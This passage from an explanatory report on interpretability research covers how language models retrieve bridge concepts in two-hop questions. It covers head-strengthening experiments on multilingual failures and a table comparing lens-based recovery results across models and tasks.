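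Strengthening the general heads gives the most useful result for interpreting wrong answers. Kim and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language and doubled these heads' output. This corrected 37–52% of the answers in Llama and 12–35% in Qwen, depending on the language, while doubling the output of random heads corrected about 10% in Llama and 5% in Qwen. Strengthening the general heads also made the models answer incorrectly 11–13% of the questions they had previously got right.

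In many of the failures in other languages, therefore, the model could retrieve the facts but didn't make enough use of them. The researchers didn't read the bridge during the failed runs, so whether a lens would have found it is unknown. The general heads' output was about equally large in failed and successful runs, so a weaker signal from them probably doesn't explain the failures.

### The results side by side

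The table lists the main results on reading or swapping bridge concepts, along with some that are easy to mistake for recovery rates. Results in different rows can't be compared because the tasks and scores differ. The last column gives the possible comparisons within a row.

| Model | Task | Lens or method | Score | Result | Valid comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5 | 50 two-hop prompts | Jacobian lens swap | Substitute's answer ranks first | 54%, 70%, 70% | Between models, with wide error margins |
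| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 192 swaps of concepts named in the prompt | Jacobian lens swap | Substitute's answer ranks first | 40%, or 53% at double strength | Between strengths |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-E4B-it, Llama-3.1-8B | Two-hop facts after giving in to peers | Jacobian lens | Top-100 rate minus decoy rate | 0.85, 0.22, 0.24, 0.03 | Between models |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Multi-hop prompts | Jacobian and logit lens | Area under the pass@k curve | 0.53 and 0.26 | Between lenses |
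| Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 9B | One Eiffel Tower prompt | Jacobian lens | Rank of "France" | First at layer 6; second to fourth at layers 25–40 | None |
| Gemma 3 4B | One spider prompt | Jacobian and logit lens | Layer where the bridge appears | 21 and after 26 | Between lenses, on this prompt only |
| LLaMA-2 7B, 13B and 70B | TwoHopFact with the subject replaced | Logit lens | Bridge scores higher on the original prompt | 71%, 72%, 78% | Between models; chance is 50% |
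| Six models tested by Biran and colleagues | Two-hop questions answered correctly | Patchscopes | Bridge named from any layer at the end of the mention | 46–75% | Between models |
| DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 | Two-fact addition over filler | Logit lens with a judge | Both numbers in the top two | 82% and 90% | Between models |
| Eight-layer model trained on invented facts | Two-hop questions | Logit lens | Layer where the bridge is clear | 5 | Between stages of training |
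| GPT-2 small and medium | Predicting the next token | Jacobian and logit lens | Rank of the predicted token | Logit lens better at nearly all layers | Between lenses; not a test of bridges |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B | Two-hop questions in four languages | Patchscopes | Language-specific heads accepted | 8–31 and 28–87 | Between models; not a recovery rate |
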